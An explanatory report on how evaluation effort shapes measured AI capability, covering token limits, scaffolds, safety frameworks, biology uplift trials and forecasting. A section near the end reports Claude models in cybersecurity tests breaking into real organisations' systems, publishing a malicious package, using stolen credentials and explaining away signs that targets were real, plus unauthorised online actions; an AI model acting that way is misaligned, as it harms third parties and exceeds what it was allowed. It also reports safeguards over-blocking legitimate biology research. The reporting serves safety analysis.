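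Evaluators face a smaller version of this problem. A model that could break into a computer network with good tools, clear instructions and a day of computing time may fail with poor tools and an hour. Like the insurer, the evaluator has a capable model but too few complements. But evaluators can usually supply what is missing within days or weeks, by writing software or paying for more computing. They can also repeat a test with one thing changed and see how much the score rises, which firms can rarely do.

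Slow adoption may still affect evaluators indirectly. Users find ways to get more out of a model, and evaluators can copy these methods. If few people use a model for demanding work, evaluators probably have fewer methods to copy.

### Ways to raise a model's score

The easiest form of elicitation is prompting, which means changing the text a model receives. An evaluator might add a few solved examples or ask the model to work through a problem step by step. Scaffolding takes more effort. In the simplest kind, called ReAct, the model takes an action such as running a command, sees the result and chooses its next action. In more elaborate kinds, one copy of the model writes a plan, a second carries it out and a third checks the work.

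Evaluators can also pay for more computing time. They can let the model work longer on one attempt, so that it can notice and fix its mistakes, or let it make many separate attempts. Repeated attempts help only if somebody can identify a successful one, which is easy if the answer is a password that opens a file and hard if it is a medical opinion.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to teach it to use a web browser or to stop it refusing requests. Refusals can look like inability, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards in place.

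### The compute-equivalent gain

An early attempt to compare these methods on one scale came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They asked how much more computing a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with an amount of computing *C*.
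2. Measure the higher score *p*\* of the same model with the improvement added.
3. Estimate *C*′, the amount of training computing that would reach *p*\* without the improvement.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

In tests of AlphaCode, a system that solves programming problems, a small version with a set of improvements solved 7.5 per cent of the problems it was given, while a larger version without the improvements solved 6.7 per cent. Training the larger version took about six times as much compute, so the improvements helped at least as much as a sixfold increase in training compute.

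Most of the methods in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Type of test | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | Facts, mathematics, dates | 1 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 | Many kinds | 10 |
| Agent that splits up tasks and learns from mistakes | Over 10 | Coding | About 80 |
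| Trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 | Mathematics | 200 |
| Training that checker on each step of the reasoning | About 8 | Mathematics | 1 |

A large gain can also mean that extra training does little to raise scores on the test. The last figure in the table comes from an improvement of 8 percentage points. A model trained with 200 times as much computing scored 20 points higher, so Davidson and colleagues calculated the gain as 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the extra training had added only 10 points, they would have calculated the gain from the same improvement as 200^(8/10), or about 69. One of their estimates, for a mathematics test, was 1.2 million, and they considered some of these figures implausible.

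Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They relied on results from the researchers who introduced each method, who may have chosen tests that favored it. The gains were also often limited to certain tasks. Training a model on human demonstrations and ratings produced a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions, but none on many other language tests.

The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have built several of the methods into ordinary training and many current models reason step by step without a prompt. Good elicitation may no longer be worth a twentyfold increase in training. The finding that fine-tuning takes little computing has held up better. It typically took less than 1 per cent of the computing used in the original training, so people who could never afford to build a leading model may be able to improve one after its release.

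### More computing time

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a model may use in one attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised its limit to 50 million tokens for a set of hacking tasks, according to its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. An attempt at the higher limit cost about 10 dollars on average and always less than 60, so an attacker could easily afford it.

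Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token limit doubled, so the last few successes take many more tokens to find. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million takes an extra 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Raising it from 40 million to 80 million takes 16 times as many extra tokens for a similar improvement, and evaluators have to make many attempts at many tasks.

The token limit has a large effect on time horizons. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of hacking task at which the best models succeed 80 per cent of the time. It was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours,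 and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

Low token limits can also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI estimated a trend about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If time horizons appeared to double every five months at the lower limit, they would double about every three months at the higher one.

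AISI still uses the lower limit for some published results because, without it, models fail too rarely for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Too few failures probably also make the 14-hour estimate uncertain. AISI acknowledges that the limit and the simple scaffold it uses understate what models can do, but they keep the results comparable.

Extra computing time helps much less in some other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside hacking and added AISI's hacking results. They raised the token limits, had the models summarise earlier work when they ran short of memory, and allowed up to 999 answers per attempt. The table compares results at the highest token limit evaluators typically use with results at the raised limit.

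| Benchmark | Subject | Typical limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
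| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the test used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points represents between one and two problems. The software figures are small partly because evaluators already allow so many tokens. AISI's summary gives a gain of about 25 per cent on software tasks, but that gain is measured from a starting point of 1 million tokens. An evaluator would miss a lot by stopping at 1 million tokens but almost nothing by using the usual limit for SWE-Bench Pro.

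On medical advice, by contrast, models stopped improving within a very small computing limit. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. A model that gives medical advice cannot check its answers in this way.

How much of the gain is usable also depends on whether answers can be checked. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the submitted answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points when the model got automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when it did not. Even the 9 points may overstate the usable gain, because a person with a real question would not know which of several answers to trust. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. This is less of a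 problem in hacking, where a break-in either works or fails, so the higher scores are a better guide to what an attacker could achieve there than to what is achievable in fields where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

Evaluators also tend to allow models less time or money per task than they allow people. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by researchers at METR, joelbkr gives the example of WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Each would probably take a person a few hours, at a cost of hundreds of dollars, but a model's attempt costs at most a few dollars. On another test, PaperBench, human researchers scored about twice as high as the best model but had four times as long. That may have been fair in early 2025, when models' results stopped improving after a few hours of work, but newer models could probably benefit from the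 extra time.

### Better scaffolding

Experiments with scaffolding have had less consistent results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on tasks that involved web search, reading files and multi-step reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, and the other two had the model write a plan before acting. One of those two also had a separate copy of the model rate the work. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold scored 28 percentage points higher than the worst on the harder tasks.

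That figure leaves out attempts affected by a software fault. When those attempts were counted as failures, the difference was 14 points, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 it was only 6. The ReAct version also had a different set of tools, which may partly explain its lower scores. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds, but at the harder level Opus gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did. If that holds more widely, evaluators cannot assume that better models will make careful elicitation unnecessary.

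METR (2026) found no such advantage for specialised coding tools. In February 2026, it compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. It resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold in 50.7 per cent of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5 per cent.

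This may be partly because companies design these products for people who check in during the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, though no user was present. METR also notes that its versions of the products were unpolished and could probably have done somewhat better.

The two studies used different tasks and models, so their results do not contradict each other. They probably differ because moving from a basic scaffold to a good one can help a lot, while moving from one good scaffold to another does little. Starace cites an earlier comparison that fits this explanation, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62 per cent with a lot. At least in software, an outside evaluator with a good general scaffold may therefore miss less capability than the amount of work behind commercial products would suggest.

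### Academic papers and older models

Academic researchers usually have less money and computing power than METR or AISI, and they take longer to publish. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far academic tests fall behind. It found 112,303 candidate papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and identified 18,574 that tested language models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields.

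One study compared the best model each paper tested with the best model available at the time of the test. It scored the models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. Across 12,668 papers, the best model tested scored a median of 10.45 points below the best available. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points. The gap between tested and available models grew by about 4 points a year. In 2025, 810 of 8,775 papers tested nothing better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

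The median depends heavily on when researchers ran their tests, which most papers do not state. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowered the median to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. Among 746 papers that gave a date, it was 3.52. Those papers may be more careful than most, but their result suggests that the 10.45-point median could be well above the typical lag at the time of testing. By design, the measure excludes the delay before publication, which also affects readers.

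Many papers also leave out how they tested the model. Of 524 papers with full text available that covered models with a reasoning mode, 21 per cent specified whether it was on. Only about 1 per cent of papers reported every relevant setting, such as the prompts, tools and scaffolding. Yet an estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A doctor who reads that AI cannot interpret heart traces may be reading about a cheap model from two years earlier that was tested without tools.

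Gringras and Salahshoor call the whole shortfall a "publication elicitation gap", but it has two parts. A paper that tests GPT-4o without tools may underestimate GPT-4o, which is an elicitation gap in the usual sense. The paper also leaves out better models that already existed, and eliciting more from GPT-4o would not fix that. The 10.45 points measure only the second part, which comes from the age and quality of the models tested.

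The audit did not repeat any tests with better models, so it does not show that the papers reached wrong conclusions. It checked whether papers with negative findings used weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference. The literature as a whole is out of date, but there is no evidence that old models in particular explain its reports of failure.

### Safety margins and determined attackers

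AI companies face the same uncertainty when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Many have published safety frameworks, which in principle require certain protections once a model passes a threshold for dangerous ability. If tests miss some of a model's ability, it can pass the threshold without anyone noticing. AISI describes a model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, which could change the decision.

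The usual way to allow for capabilities that tests miss is to add a safety margin. A company that considers a success rate of 30 per cent dangerous might require protections at 15 per cent. Davidson and colleagues proposed such a buffer in 2023 because users would keep finding improvements after a model's release. But the margin has to be at least as large as the elicitation gap, which the company does not know.

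METR used a margin based on time in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extended the trend in time horizons six months ahead and judged that further development over that period would still pose a low risk if trends held, though it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. Its judgement relied partly on what OpenAI told it about the model, including how well the tests had drawn out the model's abilities.

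Six months might not be enough where tests are badly under-resourced. On AISI's hacking tasks, the higher token limit alone made the time horizon seven times as long. AISI had earlier estimated that these horizons double every 4.7 months, and at that rate a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. METR's results probably need a smaller correction, because METR allows more tokens. In its scaffold comparison, it gave Opus 4.5 a limit of 8 million tokens, and raising that to 32 million with Claude Code barely changed the time horizon.

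Frameworks can also require repeat testing. An old result can become misleading even if the model stays the same, because scaffolds improve and computing gets cheaper. A new model needs its own tests too. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set, even though their average scores were higher. Outside evaluators cannot always keep up. METR warns that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure a model some time after release or not at all.

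A company also has to decide how much effort to expect from an attacker. Someone with 60 dollars can pay for a long attempt at a hacking task, so a test that stops at a few cents' worth of tokens is a poor guide to misuse. A government could spend millions, write its own scaffolds and fine-tune any model whose parameters it can download or steal. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across the whole range of computing budgets, to cover what both people with few resources and well-funded groups could do.

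Google DeepMind has acknowledged that the right amount of elicitation is an open question. It is especially hard to answer when elicitation includes further training. A few hundred examples might bring out an ability the model already had, but with enough examples and computing power, an attacker would be teaching it a new one. Almost any model would count as dangerous under a test that allowed for unlimited effort.

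The published frameworks contain little about how companies handle this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds, was 17 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Outsiders cannot tell how wide a safety margin is if the company has not defined the threshold it is meant to protect.

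These scores reflect what the companies had put in writing by 2025, and Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may do more or less than its framework promises. They also judged the companies against industries with decades of experience, so low scores were to be expected. Still, most companies could have done much better by adopting practices that already existed. A company that used the best of these on every point would have scored 54 per cent.

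### When tests overstate ability

Tests can also make a model look more useful than it is, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about the bar exam. A typical benchmark task has a clear goal and includes all the necessary information, whereas at work a customer may not know what they want and many of the relevant facts may be known only to a colleague.

Software benchmarks show how much scoring can matter. SWE-bench, a widely used one, uses automatic checks to score a model's fixes for real software bugs. METR researchers found that maintainers of such software would reject many of the fixes that pass. According to joelbkr, the researchers wrote "many" instead of "most" because maintainers also reject a good share of human-written changes.

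In an invented example, a model's repairs pass the automatic checks on 60 per cent of tasks, and maintainers accept half of the repairs that pass, so its usable success rate is 30 per cent. But if maintainers accept only 70 per cent of the passing repairs that people write, part of the drop comes from the maintainers' high standards. They accept the model's passing repairs 71 per cent as often as people's (0.5/0.7), which gives an adjusted success rate of about 43 per cent. The benchmark score reflects neither of these large corrections.

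The problem is probably worse for work that depends on judgement. For METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, which involved rating philosophical arguments, models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Computers can check answers in mathematics and code, which lets developers train models intensively on those subjects and also makes the subjects easy to test. Benchmarks are therefore likely to include too many of the tasks that models do best. A long time horizon also does not make a model reliable enough for an insurer to use unsupervised.

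A single test can contain some errors that understate a model's ability and others that overstate it. A low token limit may stop the model before it repairs a program, while the automatic checks accept repairs that no maintainer would. These errors need not cancel out, and giving the model more tokens will not fix the scoring. Evaluators can look for the first error by raising the limit until the score stops improving, and for the second by having experienced people judge a sample of the answers that passed.

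Overestimating and underestimating a model's capability matter to different people. An insurer that trusts an inflated score may spend 300 hours redesigning its claims process around a model that cannot do the work. A safety evaluator has more reason to worry about a score that is too low, because an attacker who fails nine times can discard those attempts and use a tenth that succeeds.

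## Whether missing skills also hold back misuse

Firms get little from a capable model until they have the right skills and routines, and attackers may face the same obstacle. Someone planning a biological attack needs laboratory experience, equipment, materials and months of undisturbed work. They also have to buy supplies without attracting attention and cannot advertise for experts. But their plan only has to work once, and no manager or regulator has to approve it.

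Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. These cases show that some people try to misuse AI models, but researchers can measure how much a model adds to people's abilities only by comparing people who have one with people who don't.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

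*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for hands-on laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people worked without guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. After everyone had four hours of training in using AI, a random draw gave 77 of them AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

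The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
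| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks, and the number of people who achieved it differed by one between the groups. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the other group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

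The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from about 7 to about 12 per cent. They had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17 per cent. The result is evidence against a very large benefit to novices, but not against a doubling of the odds.

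The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The difference in cell culture fell just short of statistical significance among all participants (*P* = 0.059) and reached it among those who attended nearly every session (*P* = 0.025). The second result is weaker evidence because it leaves out people who dropped out after being randomly assigned, and it is one of several comparisons that Hong and colleagues made. They also tested only for a benefit, which makes significance easier to reach. After seeing the results, they added an analysis that pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

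Participants' conversations with the models suggest why the benefit was not larger. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often made mistakes when working out the details of assembling DNA, and novices would have had trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Some of the shortfall therefore arose because users failed to elicit what the models could do, and more practised users might have done better.

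In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. The trial did not measure whether AI would help someone to secretly obtain a laboratory and materials and carry out the whole project.

### Better results at a computer

Models from the same period helped novices much more with biology problems on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used AI models, some used only the internet, and ten alternated between the two. The study reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But it also describes a roughly fourfold gain on one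 test as the most extreme case, so the overall figure may be a ratio of odds rather than of accuracies. If so, it would correspond to a rise in correct answers from, say, 10 to 32 per cent.

Novices using models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

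Better models cannot explain why this study found so much more uplift than the laboratory trial, because participants in both could use Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The kind of work is a more likely explanation. A model can supply most of what a written problem requires, but it cannot hold a pipette or tell that a dish of cells looks unhealthy without a picture. The participants differed too, since some in the computer study had experience testing models and writing prompts.

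Few AI companies had run trials of this kind by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) examined seven developers and found one such trial, by Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, such trials found notable uplift and contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called those protections precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have a basic science background.

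The laboratory trial included Claude Opus 4 but could not rule out a doubling of success. Its results therefore don't show that the precaution was unnecessary, and a company that acts whenever it cannot exclude a serious risk would have had no reason to change its mind.

### Averages and skilled minorities

The laboratory trial provides no direct evidence about trained people, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience. It is also out of date as a guide to current models. The newest models it included, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the trial's last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

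Even a trial that included skilled people could miss a large effect on them if it reported only the average. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a difficult procedure, and 20 of them have relevant training. The other 980 fail with or without AI. The trained people succeed 10 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent with it.

| Group | People | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Uplift (percentage points) |
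|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 980 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained people | 20 | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 2 | 10 | 0.8 |

AI raises the average success rate by less than one percentage point, yet it produces five times as many successes. If researchers drew two groups of 75 at random from this population and gave one group AI, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that nobody in either group would succeed, in which case they would probably report that AI made no difference. If they recruited only trained people, about 25 in each group would usually be enough to detect the effect.

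Trained people could also gain less than novices, because they already know much of what a model can tell them. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports how specialists rated its help with planning catastrophic scenarios on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. None of the experts rated it as equal to a world-leading expert.

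In a defensive exercise for the same model, five biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in using AI. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists, but graders could not reliably tell their plans apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The sample was very small, and the exercise did not measure uplift because no team worked without AI. Still, it suggests that a trained biologist with a good model can come close to a specialist in a neighbouring field.

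Anthropic's testers also found that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. If that is typical, a model that is often wrong could be very useful to someone who can recognise its mistakes, even if it is of little use to a novice.

### Agents that entered real computer systems

An agent might reduce the need for human skill by doing the work itself. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so for some tasks the person was already the limiting factor. An agent's ability to work alone matters most for cyberattacks, which can be carried out almost entirely on computers. In November 2025, Fortune reported that Anthropic had stopped what the company called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025).

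Some of the clearest evidence of what agents can do without a person steering them comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had built the tests, in which the model had to find secret information on another machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The four incidents involved seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic was most concerned by the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database.

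Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its targets were real, and recklessness, or a willingness to do harm to finish the task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. The model went ahead much less often when researchers reran parts of that attack with added hints that it was unauthorised, but a criminal would have no reason to supply such hints.

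The models supplied the technical skill for these attacks, kept going for many hours and recovered from dead ends, all without a person guiding them or telling them which method to use. Someone who could not have broken into these systems alone might therefore have done so with the same model and a short description of the goal.

But the incidents are weak evidence about what most unskilled people could do. Professionals set up the tests, and the models ran without the safeguards used on the public versions. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. An unskilled attacker would have to get past such safeguards or find an equally capable model without them, and either may take skill or money.

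The victims were also easy targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models used basic techniques against weaknesses such as poor passwords, and exploited no complex flaws. One model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application. This approach would suit a criminal who will accept any victim, but not one who wants to break into a particular bank. Criminals also need to make money from a break-in and avoid arrest, which the models never had to attempt. Going undetected may be easier than it sounds, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had noticed the intrusion.

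In another incident, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). None of these cases had a comparison group, so nobody can calculate uplift from them. Researchers could measure uplift by asking novices to break into a sealed test network, giving agents to a randomly chosen half, and running the agents alone as a third group.

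Agents remove less of the obstacle in biology, where somebody still has to do the physical work. Hong and colleagues say their results could become a poor guide to the future if, for example, tools automate laboratory procedures.

### How evidence becomes a decision

Anthropic has two thresholds for AI models that could help with chemical and biological weapons, corresponding roughly to help for novices and help for skilled groups. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind.

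No single test settles either question. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology questions, where experts average 0.22. Anthropic still says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, but it treats its leading models as if they had. It judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons.

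For CB-2, Anthropic has instead looked for weaknesses that would stop a model from replacing a top expert, and it concludes that the threshold has not been crossed as long as those weaknesses remain. For Mythos 5.1, the weaknesses included a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. A model can fall short of this standard and still be dangerous when skilled people use it. Anthropic described its decision on the earlier Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

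Anthropic applied the same reasoning to Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 22 September, treats it as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Claude Fable 5, so the CB-2 decision made less practical difference than it might seem.

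Such safeguards also hinder legitimate research. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards to reduce false alarms, so that they blocked about 85 per cent fewer biology requests (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both research and weapons. In November it released the same model as Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos 5.2, which organisations have to apply to use (Anthropic 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

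Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from another exercise, in which teams had 16 hours to write a research plan. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same plans without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In each of the two scenarios, at least 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without it. But the plans were still unlikely to work, since no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

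Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it. He also doubts that this method will detect a sudden jump in ability before it happens. That doubt is reasonable because a plan with one fatal flaw is not feasible, however good the rest is. Feasibility scores could therefore stay low through several releases while models fix everything else, then rise sharply when one fixes the last flaw.

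## Which warning signs forecasters can use

How much a forecaster can learn from AI's missing effect on productivity depends on how long they expect the delay to be. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that AI is highly capable. If it is not, they think there is a 95 per cent chance of seeing no productivity effect. If it is, they think delays in complementary investment would still hide the effect 80 per cent of the time. They then look at the figures and see no effect. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, the chance that AI is highly capable is now:

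(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.46

One forecaster's belief in high capability falls only from 50 to about 46 per cent. Another forecaster agrees on everything else but thinks delays would hide the effect only 20 per cent of the time, so their belief falls to about 17 per cent.

The two forecasters reach different conclusions only because they assume different delays. Seeing no effect multiplies the odds of high capability by 0.80/0.95 for the forecaster who expects a long delay, a cut of about 16%, and by 0.20/0.95 for the one who expects a short delay, a cut of about 79%. The productivity figures cannot show which assumption is right, so forecasters have to estimate the delay from other evidence, such as the history of electrification or studies of firms.

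A forecaster who gives equal weight to the two delays ends up with a probability of about 34 per cent that AI is highly capable. They should also now think that, if AI is highly capable, the long delay is four times as likely as the short one. Flat figures are therefore evidence against high capability, but they also give people who still believe in it reason to think the delay is long. This helps to explain why people can look at the same figures for years and still disagree.

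Delays in complementary investment should hide less as time passes. If they would hide a highly capable AI's effect 80 per cent of the time after three years but only 30 per cent after ten, ten years without a visible effect would lower a forecaster's belief that the AI is highly capable from 50 to 24 per cent.

More direct evidence can outweigh all this. Suppose a highly capable AI would pass a certain test 90 per cent of the time and a less capable one 10 per cent of the time. A pass would raise the two forecasters' estimates of the probability that the AI is highly capable from 46 to 88 per cent and from 17 to 65 per cent. Both would then think high capability more likely than not.

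### How early each indicator moves

Some indicators change before firms reorganise, so forecasters who use them need to assume less about the delay. However, most of these indicators are harder to interpret or harder for outsiders to see.

| Indicator | When it moves | What distorts it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP and productivity | Late, after firms reorganise | Uncounted investment, business cycles, data-centre construction | Everyone, subject to revision |
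| Adoption surveys | Before productivity | Self-reports, light use, work done by agents | Everyone |
| Gap between tasks AI could do and tasks it is used for | As people find new uses | Old estimates of what AI can do, data from one company | AI companies, and others if they publish |
| Length of tasks models complete | Around a model's release | Token limits, tidy tasks, too few long tasks | Evaluators, then everyone |
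| Research speed inside AI companies | Possibly before release | Self-reports, counts of code | Company staff |
| Asset prices and interest rates | When investors change their minds | Optimism, competition, unrelated news | Everyone |
| Incident reports | At any time | Poor detection, narrow definitions, secrecy | Developers and victims first |

National productivity figures are the least useful early warning, since US growth of about 2 per cent a year is consistent with either a modest gain from AI or none. Adoption surveys respond sooner, but their results depend on what they count. Brookings' *Counting AI* cites a survey of 850,000 US firms in which fewer than 6 per cent regularly used AI in 2018. The figure was 18 per cent when weighted by employment, because large firms were more likely to use AI. Adoption can also rise without changing results, as it did for most of the executives who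 reported no productivity effect.

### Tasks AI could do and tasks it does

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its model Claude, comes closest to measuring the adoption gap. In March 2026, Anthropic used a list of tasks in about 800 US occupations to compare the tasks that language models could speed up with those for which people were already using Claude. Earlier researchers had scored each task's feasibility as 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic counted a feasible task as covered if Claude users did it often enough at work, giving full weight to tasks they handed over completely and half weight to tasks they worked on with Claude.

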